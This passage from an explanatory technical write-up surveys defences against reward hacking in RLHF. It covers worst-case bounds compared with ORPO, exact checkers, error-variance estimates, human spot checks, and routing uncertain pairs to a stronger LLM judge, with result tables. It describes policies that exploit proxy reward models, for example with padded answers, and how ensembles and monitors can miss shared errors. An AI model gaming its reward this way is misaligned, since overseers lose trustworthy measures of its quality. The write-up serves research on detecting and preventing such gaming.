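The χ² divergence also penalizes rare exploits much more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the heavy-tailed example above, as the exploit becomes rarer, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003, while $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ rises from about 316 to 10,000.

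Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO, an earlier method by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan. ORPO subtracts a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward, so it also penalizes the part of the change that follows the proxy. In the traffic task, the proxy rewards speed while the true reward depends on commuting time. In the language-model task, the proxy is a 70-million-parameter reward model and the true reward comes from an 8-billion-parameter one. The worst-case columns are scaled so that the reference policy scores 0.

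| Task | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

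The max-min policies had much better worst cases on most tasks and always beat the reference on true reward, but ORPO had higher true reward on three of the five tasks. That comparison somewhat favors ORPO, because Laidlaw and colleagues' procedure uses the true reward to choose settings, and a developer wouldn't have it. An ensemble of reward models, tested only on the language-model task, reached 16.12, the smallest improvement of the three methods.

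All the max-min worst cases are negative, so on every task the guarantee allows for a policy worse than the reference. The reference scores zero, so copying it would have been better by this measure. Therefore, either training didn't find the best policy for its own objective or errors in estimating $L$ inflated the penalty.

A narrower set gives a more useful bound. Liu and colleagues also tried limiting the adversary to weighted sums of known features. With the proxy's features, the worst case was positive on both tasks they tested, 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. With the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacked, it fell to −0.12 for traffic and −0.17 for the pandemic.

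The developer also has to choose $r$ without knowing the true reward, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do it. They searched over values and picked the one with the best worst case. The chosen $r$ ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose. A bad choice can make the worst case much worse. When they evaluated traffic policies at $r = 0.9$, the worst case was −22 for a policy trained with $r = 0.3$ and −9,330 for one trained with $r = 0.9$. They suggest starting with a moderate value. People could estimate $r$ by rating a sample of the starting model's answers, but the estimate will be too high if the raters share the original labelers' biases.

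The correlation also doesn't constrain rewards in situations the reference policy never reaches, so the adversary can assign any reward there and the bound no longer holds. In the tomato task, the max-min policy spent about 1 in 100,000 steps in such situations, compared with 25 in 100,000 for ORPO.

### Checks from outside the ensemble

An exact checker can settle cases that assumptions about the reward can't. A program can run tests on code or compare a mathematical result with the known answer, and its result doesn't depend on labelers' preferences. A developer can add the checker to a worst-case ensemble as a member that gives wrong answers the lowest possible score. The lower-bound condition then holds for every wrong answer, even if all the learned members overrate it. The checker doesn't help rank the answers that pass, and most open-ended questions have no checker.

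Testing whether a reward model is good requires answers of mixed quality. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab tried HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests, but their 1.5-billion-parameter generator didn't pass a single test suite. Because every answer failed, the tests couldn't distinguish a good reward model from a bad one.

Without an exact checker, a developer can still measure an ensemble's error with Afrin and Shihab's correction, which uses two imperfect quality signals as references. For each prompt, the developer takes two answers, $a$ and $a'$. For signal $\ell$, let $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ be the ensemble's score minus the signal's score for $a$, less the same difference for $a'$. Over $m$ pairs, the estimated variance of the ensemble's error is

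$$\hat v = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Delta_i^{(1)}\,\Delta_i^{(2)}$$

Subtracting one answer's difference from the other's removes any offset that both answers to the prompt share. Multiplying the two signals' results, instead of squaring one signal's result, removes the signals' own random errors on average.

Suppose an ensemble scores a padded answer 0.9 and a plain one 0.4. One signal scores them 0 and 1, so $\Delta^{(1)} = 0.9 - (-0.6) = 1.5$. The other scores them 0.3 and 0.7, so $\Delta^{(2)} = 0.6 - (-0.3) = 0.9$. The product is 1.35, which indicates a large error. If the second signal shared the ensemble's preference for padding and scored them 0.9 and 0.4, $\Delta^{(2)}$ and the product would be zero, and the method would miss the error. Afrin and Shihab therefore find the method most credible when the signals work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate judge model,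 and least credible when they are two related language models.

People can check a much wider range of answers, and the most informative ones to check are those the optimizer produces, because that is where a shared error causes harm. Suppose the reward model predicts that optimized answers will beat the starting model's 90% of the time, but people prefer them in only 60 of 100 comparisons. The sampling error is about 5 percentage points, so the reward model is clearly overrating them. This works only if the checkers can see the flaw. If the original labelers preferred confident answers because they had no time to check facts, the new labelers need enough time to do so.

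Once people have found an exploit, developers can add it to the training data as the losing answer in a comparison and retrain all the members. This corrects an error the members share, which adding members trained on the same data can't do. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system did something similar by having people compare new clips from the policy as it improved. Each round fixes only the exploits people have found, and the policy may then learn another. Retraining can also overcorrect. If the new examples are all long, bad summaries, every member may learn to prefer short ones, including those that leave out the figures.

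### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Careful judgements are expensive, so *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses them only where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Its reward model predicts how much better one of two answers is than the other, which avoids the arbitrary constant in ordinary reward scores.

The method doesn't use an ensemble. One network produces a list of features $\phi$ for each pair of answers. After training, the system builds a matrix $\Sigma$ that is small in directions where the training pairs had many examples and large elsewhere. The uncertainty is

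$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}$$

which is close to 1 for familiar pairs and higher for unfamiliar ones. Below a threshold, the system uses the reward model's prediction. Above it, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, decides which answer is better or declares a tie.

Xu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 6,800 comparisons. They tested it on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, whose pairs often differ only in subtle points of content or have misleading styles. As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

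| Share sent to the judge | RewardBench, uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| About 10% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| About 25% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| About 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but the method still reached a given accuracy faster. On RewardBench, it reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random selection took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

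The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy won 28.1% of comparisons with no judge, 29.8% when the judge handled the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it handled about as many pairs chosen at random. Sending the judge a random 6% of pairs lowered the win rate to 26.5%, so differences of a point or two may be noise. These tests measured only the final policy's quality, so they don't show whether the judge delayed overoptimization.

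Asking a judge for help only when ensemble members disagree would miss shared errors, because the judge would never see an answer that all the members overrate alike. Training can make this worse, since a policy penalized for disagreement moves towards answers on which the members agree. In a related result, Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

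Xu and colleagues' trigger depends on distance from the training data, so it can send an unfamiliar answer to the judge even if every member of an ensemble would overrate it. But it misses errors learned from the training data. For example, if padded answers were common in the data and labelers preferred them, the uncertainty for a new padded answer is low and the trigger doesn't send it to the judge.

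Random checks can catch errors that every ensemble member shares, even when the ensemble shows no uncertainty about them. If 2% of a policy's answers contain a shared error, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. Random checks are less efficient because they ignore uncertainty, so it makes sense to check some uncertain answers and some random ones.

The judge has to make different mistakes from the reward model. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, the reward model alone was right 95.8% of the time and the judge, DeepSeek-R1, 95.5%. Sending the judge the most uncertain 43% of pairs across the whole benchmark raised accuracy on these questions to 98.3%, which was possible only because the two models were wrong about different pairs.
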